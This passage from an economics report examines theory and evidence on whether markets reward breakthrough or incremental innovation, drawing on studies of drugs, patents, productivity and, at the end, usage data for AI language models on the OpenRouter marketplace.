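The arguments so far depend on inventors being able to stop others from using their inventions, which is often difficult. Arrow points out that anyone who buys information can copy it at little or no cost and become a competing seller. A buyer also can't tell what the information is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and a product that uses a discovery usually reveals part of it.

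Basic research suffers most, because its results are useful mainly for making further discoveries. Arrow imagines elaborate tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. A patent might cover the uses of that metal, but the result may also prompt another inventor to test chemically related metals, and patent law would have to be impossibly complex to make that inventor pay a share. Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959, and his *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"* restates the argument that the range of inventions a piece of basic research makes possible is unpredictable but often large. One example from AI is Google's transformer, which its rivals now build on too.

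Suppose a basic discovery costs 200 and is worth 1,000 to an industry, but the firm that makes it can collect only 15% of that value, or 150. A refinement costs 30 and is worth 50, and the firm can collect 80%, or 40. The firm would make 10 on the refinement and lose 50 on the discovery, even though the discovery would create forty times as much value after costs. This result depends on refinements being harder to copy, which is plausible when an improvement relies on a firm's own equipment, data or customers, but much less so when competitors can see it by using the product.

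Inventors have several ways to keep more of the value. Patents are the obvious one, though Gilbert cites studies that found they give little protection in many industries. Nelson concedes that firms have patented some basic research, contrary to what he expected in 1959, but thinks this has caused problems because later inventors need the results. An inventor without a patent can keep the discovery secret, or build up factories and other assets that an imitator would also need. If using the invention takes specialised training, the inventor can also sell the know-how, because a customer who refuses to pay after learning it risks the inventor teaching its competitors too.

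Copying is also rarely free, and this can protect the first firm. Gilbert describes an industry in which two firms with the same new technology would undercut each other until neither made a profit. A second firm couldn't recover what it spent developing the technology, so a rational firm wouldn't copy it, and the first firm would have a monopoly without a patent. This works only if imitation is costly and the second firm can see that the first has succeeded.

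A head start may be enough to recover the cost of a breakthrough even if rivals catch up. If the discovery that cost 200 earns its owner 25 a month until others can match it, the owner needs a lead of eight months to break even. A short lead can therefore pay for a breakthrough when revenue arrives quickly, while a slow-selling product might need years of protection.

Companies may also specialise in refinement because someone else has already paid for the breakthroughs. Arrow observed that universities, governments and private individuals carried out most basic research, partly for reasons other than money.

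### Waiting for an uncertain return

Even a discovery that its owner can protect may take too long or fail too often to attract money. Compare two projects that cost the same. One has a 90% chance of earning 20 after one year, and the other has a 5% chance of earning 1,000 after eight years. Before allowing for the delay, the expected return is 18 on the safe project and 50 on the long shot. Investors discount money that arrives later, because they could have earned a return elsewhere in the meantime:

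present value = chance of success × payoff / (1 + r)^years

At a discount rate r of 20% a year, the safe project is worth 15.0 and the long shot 11.6. At 10%, the safe project is worth 16.4 and the long shot 23.3. They are worth the same at about 16%. Firms with the same technical prospects can therefore make opposite choices, depending on what it costs them to raise money.

Risk is a separate problem from delay. Arrow argues that society should fund any project whose expected return is higher than the market rate, however uncertain that return is. But a firm that can't afford to fail will turn down some of those projects. It can't buy insurance against failure, because a firm that was paid for failing would have less reason to succeed. Shareholders can protect themselves by owning small parts of many companies, but the managers who choose the projects can't divide their careers among many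 companies.

Arrow's suggested solution is for a large corporation to act as its own insurer by running many projects, each small compared with its revenue. With 20 independent long shots of the kind just described, the chance of at least one success is 64%, and with 60 it is 95%. One success in 60 covers the cost of the whole portfolio if each project costs less than about 7.8 at the 10% discount rate. Most projects return nothing and a few return a great deal, so judging the portfolio by its typical project would make breakthroughs look unprofitable.

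A portfolio can't help with delay, and it doesn't reduce risk much if all the projects depend on the same idea. It also doesn't work if a single project takes most of the budget. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, C. J. Hitch of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, described how this had happened in aviation. Before the Second World War, aircraft companies built competing prototypes with their own money, and the losers lost their investment. By the time Hitch wrote, a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, and no company could take that risk alone.

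Companies can also make long shots cheaper by testing them in stages. Arrow recommends starting with a wide variety of studies and dropping the less promising ones as information comes in. Suppose the long shot costs 15 but is worth only 11.6 at a discount rate of 20%. A firm that must pay everything in advance should refuse. But if an early test costing 3 eliminates 80% of such projects, without rejecting any that would have succeeded, the firm spends the other 12 only a fifth of the time. The average cost falls to 5.4, which makes the long shot a good investment. Real tests do reject good ideas, especially those whose benefits appear only at large scale.

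### How success makes experiments less attractive

Even a firm that knows all this could drift towards refinement. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes exploration, experimenting with new possibilities, from exploitation, refining and using what an organisation already knows. An organisation needs both, and they compete for the same people and money.

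Exploitation usually produces results sooner than exploration, and their causes are easier to identify. An engineer who improves an existing product may know within weeks whether the change worked, while one who tries a new approach may wait years, and the benefit may go to another department. Managers who reward what has worked will therefore tend to reward exploitation. As the organisation gets better at its existing method, improving that method further becomes more attractive than trying an alternative nobody has practised. March warns that an organisation can become so good at an inferior method that it never adopts a better one.

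March studied the problem by simulating an organisation of 50 people who hold beliefs about 30 facts. The organisation also has an official view of each fact. Members gradually adopt the official view, which itself gradually changes to match the beliefs of members who are right more often than it is. Everyone eventually agrees, though not always on the truth. The organisation learned most when its members were slow to adopt the official view, because their disagreements gave it something to learn from. When the facts changed over time and nobody joined or left, the accuracy of the official view rose at first and then fell to the level of chance. Replacing some members with newcomers prevented this decline.

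Members in the simulation learn only from the official view and never test a belief against the world, so the simulation exaggerates the danger for a company whose customers complain or whose experiments fail. It is still useful to managers, who can preserve exploration by hiring people with unfamiliar ideas or keeping one research group separate from the main product, even if day-to-day rewards favour exploitation.

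### The best customers' demands

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that firms can fail because they are well managed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, by Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh, breaks the theory down into four elements:

1. Established firms keep improving their products in the ways their existing customers value, which Christensen calls sustaining innovation.
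2. These improvements eventually exceed what most customers can use.
3. A rival offers something simpler and cheaper to customers the established firms care little about. The established firms could respond but don't, because their best customers aren't interested and the profits look small.
4. The rival's product improves until it takes over the main market, and the established firms flounder.

King and Baatartogtokh interviewed at least one expert about each of 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor used as examples. They didn't mention disruption until the end of the interviews, to avoid influencing the answers. The experts saw sustaining innovation in 53 cases, products that exceeded customers' needs in 17, established firms that could have responded but failed to in 47, and established firms that floundered in 48. Only seven cases had all four.

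Some cases fit disruption theory very poorly. Local butchers lost business to the large meatpackers of the 1880s, but they had used the same tools for decades and were not innovating. Post offices had neither the skills nor the freedom over prices and labour to compete with email. The theory has also led to a wrong forecast. Christensen and Joseph Bower warned makers of 2.5-inch disk drives that the 1.8-inch drive would displace them, but the 2.5-inch drive survived and manufacturers stopped making the smaller one. King and Chris Tucci had already tested the theory in two articles, from 1999 and 2001, which Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* describes as showing its flaws.

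The test was harsher than the count of seven suggests, because experts saw excessive performance in only 17 cases, so no more than 17 could match the whole theory. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) describes the test as very literal and calls for more caution in interpreting it. But if the four elements were unrelated, about four or five of the 77 cases would have had all of them by chance. Seven is not much more, and Christensen and Raynor had chosen the cases as illustrations. The theory describes a pattern that does occur, but doesn't establish that it is common.

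The products that firms neglect in Christensen's theory are often technically modest and, at least at first, worse than the firms' own. Reading the theory as a claim that firms neglect breakthroughs is therefore a mistake. If a firm's best customers ask for a breakthrough, listening to them encourages the firm to pursue one. In AI, customers who want to hand over the longest possible tasks may push companies towards greater capability, while a cheap, limited model is closer to Christensen's idea of a disruptive product.

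### Innovating to escape competition

Arrow's replacement effect implies that firms with small profits have the most to gain from innovation. Philippe Aghion and several co-authors turned this into a theory of how competition affects firms at different technical levels. In their models, firms advance one step at a time. Two firms at the same level compete mainly on price, and whichever moves a step ahead escapes that competition for a while.

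Suppose that when competition is gentle, two equal firms earn 30 each, and a firm one step ahead earns 60. Moving ahead is then worth 30. If competition is fierce, the equal firms earn only 5 each and the leader earns 55, so moving ahead is worth 50. Fiercer competition therefore lowers profits but gives equal firms more reason to innovate. A firm that is one step behind and earns nothing has less reason to innovate, because catching up brings it 5 instead of 30, and it may give up.

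The theory therefore predicts that more competition will first increase innovation and then reduce it. As competition grows, equal firms try harder to get ahead. Once one succeeds, the industry has a leader and a follower, and the follower has less reason to invest. If competition is fierce enough, industries spend most of their time in this unequal state.

These models are better at explaining how much firms innovate than how big their innovations are, because every step in them is the same size. A firm that wants to escape competition may still prefer a bigger step. If rivals can copy a small improvement within weeks, the firm's lead lasts only weeks, whereas a large improvement that takes them a year to match might justify a much higher cost. Small steps are better if a firm can take them faster than its rivals can copy them.

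A follower may have an even stronger reason to attempt a jump. In some models of patent races, discovery is certain once a firm has done enough research, so a follower that is far enough behind can't win. It drops out, and the leader no longer has to hurry. Gilbert compares the leader to a sailing boat that stays in front by blocking its rivals' wind instead of putting up more sail. If discovery is uncertain, however, the follower can overtake the leader, so it has a reason to stay in. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that some earlier models weren't really races, because they assumed that past research had no effect on a firm's present chances, so nobody could ever pull ahead.

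### When only first place pays

In some markets the best product takes most of the revenue. A second model in March's paper shows why these winner-take-all markets encourage risk-taking. In the model, each firm's performance is partly random and only the best performer wins. Knowledge usually raises a firm's average performance, but it often makes performance more predictable too, which can reduce the firm's chance of an exceptional result.

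Suppose every firm's performance has an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 1. One firm switches to a riskier strategy, which lowers its average to −0.5 but doubles its spread to 2. If it has one rival, its chance of winning falls from 50% to 41%. With four rivals, its chance rises from 20% to about 23%, and with 100 rivals, from 1% to about 7%. The winning performance is likely to be better when there are more competitors, so being reliably good helps less.

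March adds that weaker firms have the most reason to gamble, and that this can force stronger firms to gamble too. But the model also implies that firms should avoid risk if the worst performer loses everything and all the others do well. A supplier of software for hospitals or banks may be in this position, because its customers will accept a second-best product but not a serious failure. The same AI company could face both kinds of competition if it competes to be known for the best model and also for contracts that it would lose after a single bad mistake.

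Skewed rewards also help explain why investors may back breakthroughs that customers have so far shown little interest in. An investor who owns shares in 60 risky companies needs only one or two of them to succeed, but a customer usually depends on a single supplier. If that supplier's product fails, the success of a product someone else bought doesn't make up for the loss.

### When should each prediction hold?

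*Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) reconciles many of these arguments with two principles. Firms innovate more when sales are contestable, meaning that a better product would win profitable customers from rivals or stop rivals from taking them, and when returns are appropriable, meaning that the innovator can keep enough of the value it creates. Shapiro uses these principles to judge mergers, but they also apply to the choice between breakthroughs and incremental improvement.

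A dominant firm has little reason to attempt a breakthrough if customers find it hard to switch and newcomers can't enter. It should still make improvements that cut its costs or persuade existing customers to pay more. If newcomers can enter, it should also defend itself with moderate improvements, and the inventions that make its product obsolete are more likely to come from outside the firm. When customers switch easily, a large advance is more valuable, but an imitator can also win them back more easily.

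Fast copying should favour refinement most when a breakthrough costs a lot upfront and earns money slowly. The balance may differ in a fast-growing market, where even a brief lead is worth more. *Competition, innovation incentives and the ex ante conservation of capital* (Ruble, 2017), a preliminary paper, studies firms that can choose when to innovate and how far to go. It finds that competitive firms are more likely to choose drastic innovations in markets with high growth and volatility. It also finds that if protection against imitation is even slightly imperfect, a monopolist can value a sufficiently pioneering idea more than a competitive firm would, the reverse of Arrow's ranking.

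A firm's finances can matter as much as its market. A firm that must pay 20% a year for capital, or can afford only one large project, should favour incremental improvements, while one that has cheaper capital and can fund dozens of independent projects can pursue long shots, particularly if it can abandon them early. Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms were better able to finance research, but Shapiro thinks this matters much less now that venture capital and other sources of finance are well developed.

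Markets as a whole favour incremental improvement only if something stops newcomers, as well as established firms, from pursuing breakthroughs. A newcomer has no existing profits to protect, so it may still find a breakthrough worthwhile, and investors with many other holdings may be willing to fund it. Rapid copying could deter newcomers, as could costs too high for any outsider to finance or customers who won't switch even to a much better product.

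## What have studies of other industries found about rewards for breakthroughs?

Economic theory offers good reasons for markets to favour either breakthroughs or refinement, so only data can show which reasons matter most. Researchers have studied medicines, groceries, patents and the payrolls of almost every American company. Their results suggest that a successful breakthrough usually earns more than a successful refinement, but that refinement accounts for most projects and probably for most economic growth. It is much harder to tell whether breakthroughs are the better investment, because most of the data leave out failed attempts.

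### Payoff per success and payoff per attempt

Suppose a refinement costs 10, has an 80% chance of working and is worth 15 if it does. An attempt at a breakthrough also costs 10, but has a 10% chance of working and is worth 150 if it does. A successful breakthrough is worth ten times as much as a successful refinement, but the average payoff per attempt is 15 for the breakthrough and 12 for the refinement. If the breakthrough's chance of success were 5%, its average payoff would be 7.5, which is less than it costs. Someone who saw only the successes would see a payoff of 150 whether the chance was 10% or 5%, so they could not tell whether the attempt was a good investment.

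This error, called survivorship bias, can affect any study that starts from launched products, granted patents or companies still in business. It exaggerates the rewards of breakthroughs more than those of refinements, because more attempts at breakthroughs fail. In the example, a list of successes leaves out one in five refinements and nine in ten attempts at a breakthrough.

Successful breakthroughs would earn more than successful incremental projects even in a market that favoured neither. A sensible firm won't fund a project with a 10% chance of success unless success would be worth at least ten times the cost, so the risky projects that get funded are those with large potential payoffs. To show that a market favours breakthroughs, a study would have to find that attempts at them, including failures, earn a higher average return after adjusting for delay and risk.

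### New drugs and new groceries

Many of these studies measure how much investors reward a company by using an event study, which compares the change in its share price around an announcement with the change in the rest of the market. If a company worth $10 billion rises by 2% on a day when the market rises by 1%, the abnormal return is 1%, or $100 million. This measures only the part of the announcement that investors didn't expect. If a drug would be worth $500 million once approved, and investors already thought it had an 80% chance of approval, its approval would add only $100 million to the company's value.

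*Sources and Financial Consequences of Radical Innovation* (2003), by Sorescu, Chandy and Prabhu, covers 255 drugs that 66 companies introduced between 1991 and 2000. The researchers used the American drug regulator's classifications to judge separately whether each drug used new technology and whether it offered patients a large gain. Of the 255 drugs, 135 had a new active ingredient but were therapeutically similar to drugs already on sale, and 40 promised a clear improvement with a familiar ingredient. They call only the other 80 (31%) "radical", because these had a new ingredient and also promised a clear improvement.

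A minority of firms produced most of the radical drugs, and the financial rewards varied greatly. Companies that gave each product more marketing and technical support earned much more from their radical drugs. The reward for a breakthrough therefore depends partly on a company's existing sales force and laboratories, which helps explain why small inventors sell their discoveries to larger firms. Of the 255 drugs, 46 were licensed or sold during clinical trials.

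All 255 drugs reached the market, so the sample can't be used to estimate the average return on trying to develop a radical drug. Patents on drug molecules are also unusually hard to get around, so breakthroughs in other industries might earn much less.

Sorescu and Spanjol (2008), in *Innovation's Effect on Firm Value and Risk*, compared breakthrough and incremental products more directly, using more than 20,000 new consumer goods of the kind sold in supermarkets. They separated normal profits, which are just enough to compensate investors for their money and risk, from economic rents, which are profits beyond that. Both kinds of product were associated with higher normal profits, but only breakthroughs were associated with higher rents. Breakthroughs also made the company a riskier investment, but above-normal share returns made up for the added risk.

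This is some of the clearest evidence against the claim that investors reward incremental improvement more than breakthroughs. But it covers products that companies launched after dropping many others. Breakthroughs in groceries are also modest compared with a new drug or a new kind of computer, and they usually cost far less to develop. Well-run companies may also have both more original products and higher profits without one causing the other.

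Other industries need not follow the same pattern. Rubera and Kirca (2012), in *Firm Innovativeness and Its Performance Outcomes*, reviewed research on young and old companies, in high-tech and low-tech industries, inside and outside the United States. The predominant view was that innovative companies perform better, but findings varied substantially between studies.

### What a patent adds to a share price

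Patents allow a much larger test, because the American patent office has published new ones every week for a century. In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth* (2017), Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues estimated the value of 1.8 million patents granted to listed American companies between 1926 and 2010. The office issues patents on Tuesdays, so the researchers measured how each company's shares moved relative to the market from Tuesday to Thursday.

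Most of that movement has nothing to do with the patent. Share prices vary only slightly more in weeks when a company receives one, and from this difference Kogan and colleagues calculated that patents explain about 1.5% of the variation. They used this figure to shrink each price movement to the part that the patent probably caused. They then converted the result into money:

patent value = (r × M) / (N × (1 − p))

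Here r is the part of the return due to patents, M is the company's market value on the day before, N is the number of patents it received that day, and p is the probability of approval that investors had already assumed. Kogan and colleagues set p at 56%, the average success rate of applications in the 1990s. If a $10 billion company receives two patents and r is 0.3%, each patent is worth about $34 million.

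The median patent was worth $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, the average one $10.4 million, and those in the top 1% more than $121 million each. The published distribution implies that the most valuable tenth of patents account for at least 37% of the total value, and the less valuable half for less than a tenth.

However, much of this inequality comes from the size of the companies rather than the inventions. The threshold for the top 1% is 38 times the median in dollars, but only four times the median as a percentage of the company's value. A 0.3% rise is worth a hundred times as much at a company that is a hundred times as large. Adding company size to their statistical model let Kogan and colleagues explain 71% of the variation in patent values, up from 21%. The figures therefore can't show that investors pay vastly more for better ideas.

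A patent's scientific importance, usually measured by how many later patents cite it, was weakly related to its financial value. Each additional citation was associated with a 0.1% to 3.2% higher value, and the lowest figure comes from comparing patents that the same company received in the same year. In 2001, for example, IBM patented a system for reserving a place in the queue for an aeroplane toilet. Its 21 citations put it in the top fifth of that year's patents, but IBM's share price barely moved and the company later let the patent lapse. A patent on a minor advance can also be valuable if it is very good at keeping competitors out.

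Some of the largest stock gains went to companies whose patents claimed a whole field. The shares of Genex, a biotechnology company, rose 67% more than the market in the three days after it received a patent on a type of artificial antibody. Amazon gained 34%, or $900 million, in the two days after patenting the use of electronic shopping carts to recommend products.

Innovation also shifted business between competitors. A company whose patents were worth one standard deviation more than usual grew 2.5% to 4.6% more over five years. If its competitors' patents were worth that much more, it grew 2.7% to 5.1% less. When Kogan and colleagues weighted patents by citations instead, competitors' inventions no longer appeared to slow a company's growth. Commercially valuable inventions seem to take customers from other firms in a way that scientifically influential ones don't.

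The dollar values are probably too high. Kogan and colleagues assume that no patent has a negative value, so even a useless one gets a small positive estimate. In a survey of European inventors, about 68% of patents were worth less than €1 million, although small firms and individuals owned some of those. A more important limit is that the estimates leave out research projects that produced nothing worth patenting, along with their costs.

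### Do investors underrate good research?

A market could eventually reward breakthroughs but still undervalue the research that leads to them. In *Misvaluing Innovation*, Cohen, Diether and Malloy (2012) tested whether investors notice which companies are good at research. They measured each American company's ability by using the previous eight years of data to estimate how strongly its spending on research and development (R&D) had predicted later sales growth. They then compared companies that spent a similarly large share of their sales on R&D but differed in ability.

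Comparing the share returns of the two groups requires an adjustment for risk. Investors demand a higher average return for bearing risks that hit many companies together, such as a recession, because owning many shares doesn't protect against them. If a share returns 15% a year and others with the same exposure to these risks return 12%, only the extra 3 percentage points suggest that investors had priced it too low.

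Between 1980 and 2009, companies with high ability and high R&D spending returned 1.22% a month more than a safe investment, and 0.78% a month remained after adjusting for four known patterns in share returns. Companies that spent as much but had poor records returned 0.15% a month less than expected from those patterns, so the gap between the two groups was 0.93% a month, or about 11% a year. High-ability companies also later produced more patents and new products, which suggests that the measure of ability captures a real skill. About 70% of the companies in the top fifth for ability were still there a year later, compared with the 54% that random data would produce.

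The higher returns came mainly in the first year, and the shares did not fall back afterwards. That is more consistent with investors recognizing good research slowly than with investors overreacting to it. The gap was smaller for companies that gave investors more guidance about their earnings. Cohen and colleagues found similar patterns in Britain, Japan and Germany, and in American data from 1974 to 1980.

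The size of the gap is very uncertain, because the group of skilled, high-spending companies contained only ten shares in an average month. The published statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 2% to 21% a year. CFA Institute (2013), commenting on an interview with Malloy, questions whether such companies beat the market or just earn a return suited to their risk. The adjustment for known risks can't settle that question, because no list of them is complete. CFA Institute adds that investors may have trouble exploiting the pattern if few of the shares change hands.

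A company can score very well on this measure of ability without being original, as long as its R&D spending reliably produces better versions of a successful product. The result therefore supports the view that investors undervalue effective research, whether it leads to breakthroughs or refinements.

In a 2018 study summarised by the asset manager Mirova, Hirshleifer, Hsu and Li came closer to measuring originality. They looked at listed American firms from 1981 to 2006 and counted how many classes of technology each company's recent patents drew on. When originality was one standard deviation higher, profitability returned to its normal level about 14.5% more slowly and varied about 11% less over the next five years. After adjusting for risk, shares in the most original companies also outperformed those in the least original.

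More stable profits can be consistent with Sorescu and Spanjol's finding that breakthroughs increase risk. A company can combine knowledge from many fields without betting on a single radical product, and a combination that rivals find hard to copy should protect its profits. Both studies leave out companies that failed before they had a record to measure, and this omission matters most for young firms built around one new idea.

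### Who produces economic growth?

Share prices show what an innovation is worth to its owner, but the economy as a whole may get most of its growth from work that earns each firm very little. In *How Destructive is Innovation?* (2019), Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow estimated how much American productivity growth came from firms improving their own products, from firms taking over a competitor's product with a better version, and from entirely new products.

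Garcia-Macia and colleagues used employment records from 1983 to 2013 for all private businesses outside farming, 4 to 5 million firms at a time. The records don't describe innovations, so the researchers inferred them from changes in employment. A firm usually grows a little when it improves its own product, but may double in size when it captures a rival's, while the rival shrinks or closes. If most changes in employment are small, most innovation is probably firms improving what they already sell. The researchers built a model of these two processes and a third, the creation of new products, and adjusted it until its simulated firms grew, shrank and closed roughly as the real ones had.

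| Source of productivity growth | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms improving their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Firms taking over rivals' products | 28% | 28% | 23% |
| Entirely new products | 13% | 9% | 5% |
| *Information technology only:* firms improving their own products | 77% | 61% | 78% |
| *Information technology only:* firms taking over rivals' products | 17% | 36% | 15% |

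Firms that were at least five years old produced between two thirds and four fifths of all growth. When the analysis followed firms from year to year, those in their first year accounted for 31% of new jobs but only 9% of productivity growth between 2003 and 2013. Firms older than 15 years accounted for 36% of new jobs and 51% of productivity growth.

In information technology, the sector most like AI, takeovers of rivals' products supplied a larger share of growth when progress was fastest. Productivity growth rose from about 12% a year to 26% in the decade from 1993, then dropped to 10%. Multiplying each source's share of growth by these rates shows that takeovers supplied about half of the acceleration. Improvement by existing firms was the larger source of growth throughout.

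But these figures don't measure the size of innovations. Garcia-Macia and colleagues assume that an improvement is equally large, on average, whether a firm improves its own product or a rival's. For the first decade, the average improvement was a quality gain of about 7.5%. The method counts an established firm's radical improvement to its own product as own-product improvement, and it counts a newcomer winning customers with a slightly better version as a takeover. The study is therefore strong evidence that established firms matter, but only indirect evidence that small improvements do.

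The estimates also depend on using changes in jobs to infer innovation. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues adjusted the data for 2003 to 2013 using changes in manufacturers' productivity, the share of growth from firms' improvements to their own products fell from 73% to 41%, less than the 49% from takeovers. When they measured changes in jobs over one year instead of five, the share from own-product improvements rose to 83%. These improvements were important in every version, but whether they account for most growth depends on the data.

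In the model, the reward for an innovation can also differ from its contribution to growth. A product that becomes 7.5% better attracts about 24% more sales, before wages adjust. If it used to sell 100, its owner gains 24 by improving it, while a competitor that makes the same improvement takes over the whole product and gains 124. The economy benefits equally in both cases, but the competitor's reward is about five times as large. This is Arrow's replacement effect again, and it means that owners' improvements can supply most of the growth while takeovers earn the larger rewards.

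### Large firms and influential patents

Akcigit and Kerr (2018), in *Growth through Heterogeneous Innovations*, distinguish internal innovations, which improve a firm's existing products, from external innovations, which win it new product lines. One clue to which kind a patent represents is whether it builds on the same firm's earlier patents or on other firms'. Using patent and census data for American companies, Akcigit and Kerr found that internal innovation grows moderately faster with a firm's size than external innovation does, so a company's research tends to shift towards improving its existing products as it expands.

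An earlier version of Akcigit and Kerr's work calls the two kinds exploitation and exploration, the words March used. It also reports a citation-based test indicating that inventions by small firms and newcomers help other firms more, relative to their size. If so, other firms get more of the benefit from the innovators most inclined to explore, which would weaken those innovators' reward. The word "moderately" matters, though, because large firms still explore. The evidence also covers only firms that patent, and many innovative firms outside manufacturing don't. An external innovation may also be just a familiar product from a new supplier.

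Breakthroughs may still contribute substantially to growth. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021) compared the text of American patents from 1840 onwards to find those that were unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones. Such patents probably introduced something new that other inventors took up. The researchers call the patents that best fit this pattern breakthroughs. These came in waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communication after 1980.

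An earlier version of the paper reports that the number of breakthroughs strongly predicts productivity, in individual sectors and in the whole economy, and that patents with high scores tend to have higher market values. But the way patents are scored builds in survivorship bias, because a completely new patent that leads nowhere has no later patents resembling it and so scores badly. Kelly and colleagues can therefore show that influential novelty is valuable, but not that novelty is valuable on average.

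The scores also depend on how well a computer can judge whether two patents are alike. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) compares several methods with the judgements of experts and non-experts. Recent language models did significantly better than older techniques such as TF-IDF, which compares documents by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. Kelly and colleagues used a variant of TF-IDF, so newer methods might select a different set of breakthroughs. A change in a field's vocabulary could also look like a wave of inventions, because inventors can describe an old idea in new words.

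The importance of breakthroughs in this study is compatible with the importance of firms improving their own products in the employment data, because the two studies attribute gains to different points in the same process. When electric motors became available, for example, thousands of factories used them to make their existing products more cheaply. The method of Garcia-Macia and colleagues would have credited the gain to those factories, while Kelly and colleagues would have traced it to a few electrical patents.

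### Projects that firms pass over

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), by Budish, Roin and Williams, looks for good cancer research projects that nobody tried, which studies of successful innovations would miss. A company usually patents a drug before testing it, and the patent lasts 20 years from the application. A drug that needs five years of trials may therefore have 15 years of protected sales, while one that needs 15 years of trials has only five.

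The length of a clinical trial depends heavily on how long patients live. Budish, Roin and Williams compared two studies of prostate cancer. One tested a treatment for patients whose cancer had spread, and followed them for a median of 12.8 months. The other tested a treatment for early-stage cancer and took a median of 9.1 years to show a benefit. Using data on cancer trials from 1973 to 2011, they found that companies invested less in cancers and stages of disease with longer survival times, although these often affect many patients.

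Budish, Roin and Williams made two comparisons to check whether research was scarcer for patients with longer survival because they needed new drugs less or because their diseases were harder to treat. The shortage largely disappeared in blood cancers, where regulators often accept early signs such as blood counts instead of waiting to see who survives. The number of publicly funded trials also varied less with survival time than the number of private ones. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

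That total depends on strong assumptions about how many more drugs the extra research would have produced. The study also concerns slow projects, which aren't always novel. Even a minor improvement to a drug for early-stage cancer would need a long trial, while a radical new drug for dying patients might need only a short one. The results suggest that a breakthrough is at the greatest disadvantage when it takes a long time to prove that it works.

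*Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (2022), by Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou, measures novelty directly. It follows drug candidates from the start of development, so unlike most of these studies it includes failures. It compares each candidate's chemical structure with those of earlier candidates and classes it as novel if none are similar. Novel candidates were less likely to win approval, but the patents behind them showed more signs of being valuable, which is the trade-off between a low chance of success and a large reward.

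Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou then looked at how companies responded to unexpected money. In 2003, Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans. Companies could expect higher profits if they already sold drugs used by older people and those drugs had years of protection from generic competition left. These companies developed more novel drug candidates. If they had already been funding every worthwhile project, a windfall from old drugs should not have changed their choice of new ones. Even large companies therefore seem to turn down promising but risky projects when they are short of money, as theories of costly finance and risk aversion predict.

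The conclusion isn't certain, because the new insurance also made some future drugs more profitable, and managers with spare cash sometimes waste it. An unusual molecule may also treat a disease no better than a familiar one. Still, the firms' response to the windfall is good evidence that their finances, as well as the quality of their ideas, affect how much they pursue novel drugs.

Large companies have also moved away from the basic science that makes some breakthroughs possible. In *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi found that publishing by company scientists fell across a range of industries from 1980 to 2006. The stock-market value associated with a company's scientific publications fell as well, while the value associated with its patents remained stable.

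Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi doubt that the drop in publications came mainly from companies continuing their research without publishing it. They found that science was still useful to inventors, but that companies gained less from doing it themselves, as one would expect if they could increasingly use discoveries made elsewhere. The retreat from research is therefore better evidence that large firms began leaving the early stages to universities and start-ups than that markets stopped rewarding breakthroughs.

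### Why the results are compatible

An industry can offer large prizes for breakthroughs, grow mainly through improvement, and still invest too little in novelty. Suppose firms undertake 90 refinements and 10 attempts at a breakthrough, with the same odds and payoffs as the hypothetical projects at the start of this section. On average, 72 refinements succeed and produce a total of 1,080, while one breakthrough succeeds and produces 150. Refinement then accounts for 88% of the value, but each attempt at a breakthrough earns an average profit of 5, compared with 2 for each refinement.

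Firms might still avoid the option that is more profitable on average, because even a company that makes all ten attempts has a 35% chance of earning nothing, and a long delay could cancel the advantage in profit. The cancer trials and the Medicare windfall suggest that delay and lack of money discourage such projects.

A high average return wouldn't prove that firms should attempt many more breakthroughs, because they presumably try their best ideas first. If the eleventh attempt has only a 5% chance of success, it loses money even though the first ten were profitable on average. The Medicare study is especially useful here because it shows which projects companies add when they have more to spend, though it can't show whether those projects eventually paid for themselves.

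The largest gap in the evidence is the cost of failures. Drug companies have to test their products in trials that outsiders can often follow, so researchers can count the drugs that never reached the market. In most other industries, a company can abandon a project without outsiders knowing it existed, so estimates of the return on breakthroughs depend on guesses about how many other projects were tried.

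## Do AI customers and investors pay more for leaps or for refinements?

Studies of other industries mostly rely on yearly accounts and share prices, but for AI, one large marketplace publishes daily usage figures for hundreds of models. Customers there move quickly to better models and pay more for them, but there is little evidence that they pay extra when an improvement arrives in one step rather than gradually. Investors have paid enormous sums for companies near the frontier. Yet two of the sharpest market reactions to AI models followed the arrival of a cheap rival and of an additional competitor, neither of which was clearly the most capable model to date.

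### What a new model replaces

OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through a single connection. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, analysed its data from January to April 2025 and found that demand for a successful new model jumped at release and levelled off within a few weeks. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, followed the market to December and added data from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The ten leading models in December had about 60% of OpenRouter's usage that month, up from about 30% in September and none in February, before any of them had been released.

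Some new models mainly drew usage from an older model by the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Other models seemed to expand the market. Gemini 2.0 Flash was fast and cheap but well short of the frontier, and it gained many users without a visible drop in usage of other models.

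Anthropic charged the same for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a customer who switched brought in more revenue only if they also used it more. This is a milder version of Arrow's replacement effect. The upgrade may still have been very valuable to Anthropic if those customers would otherwise have left for a competitor, but comparing usage before and after the release can't show that.

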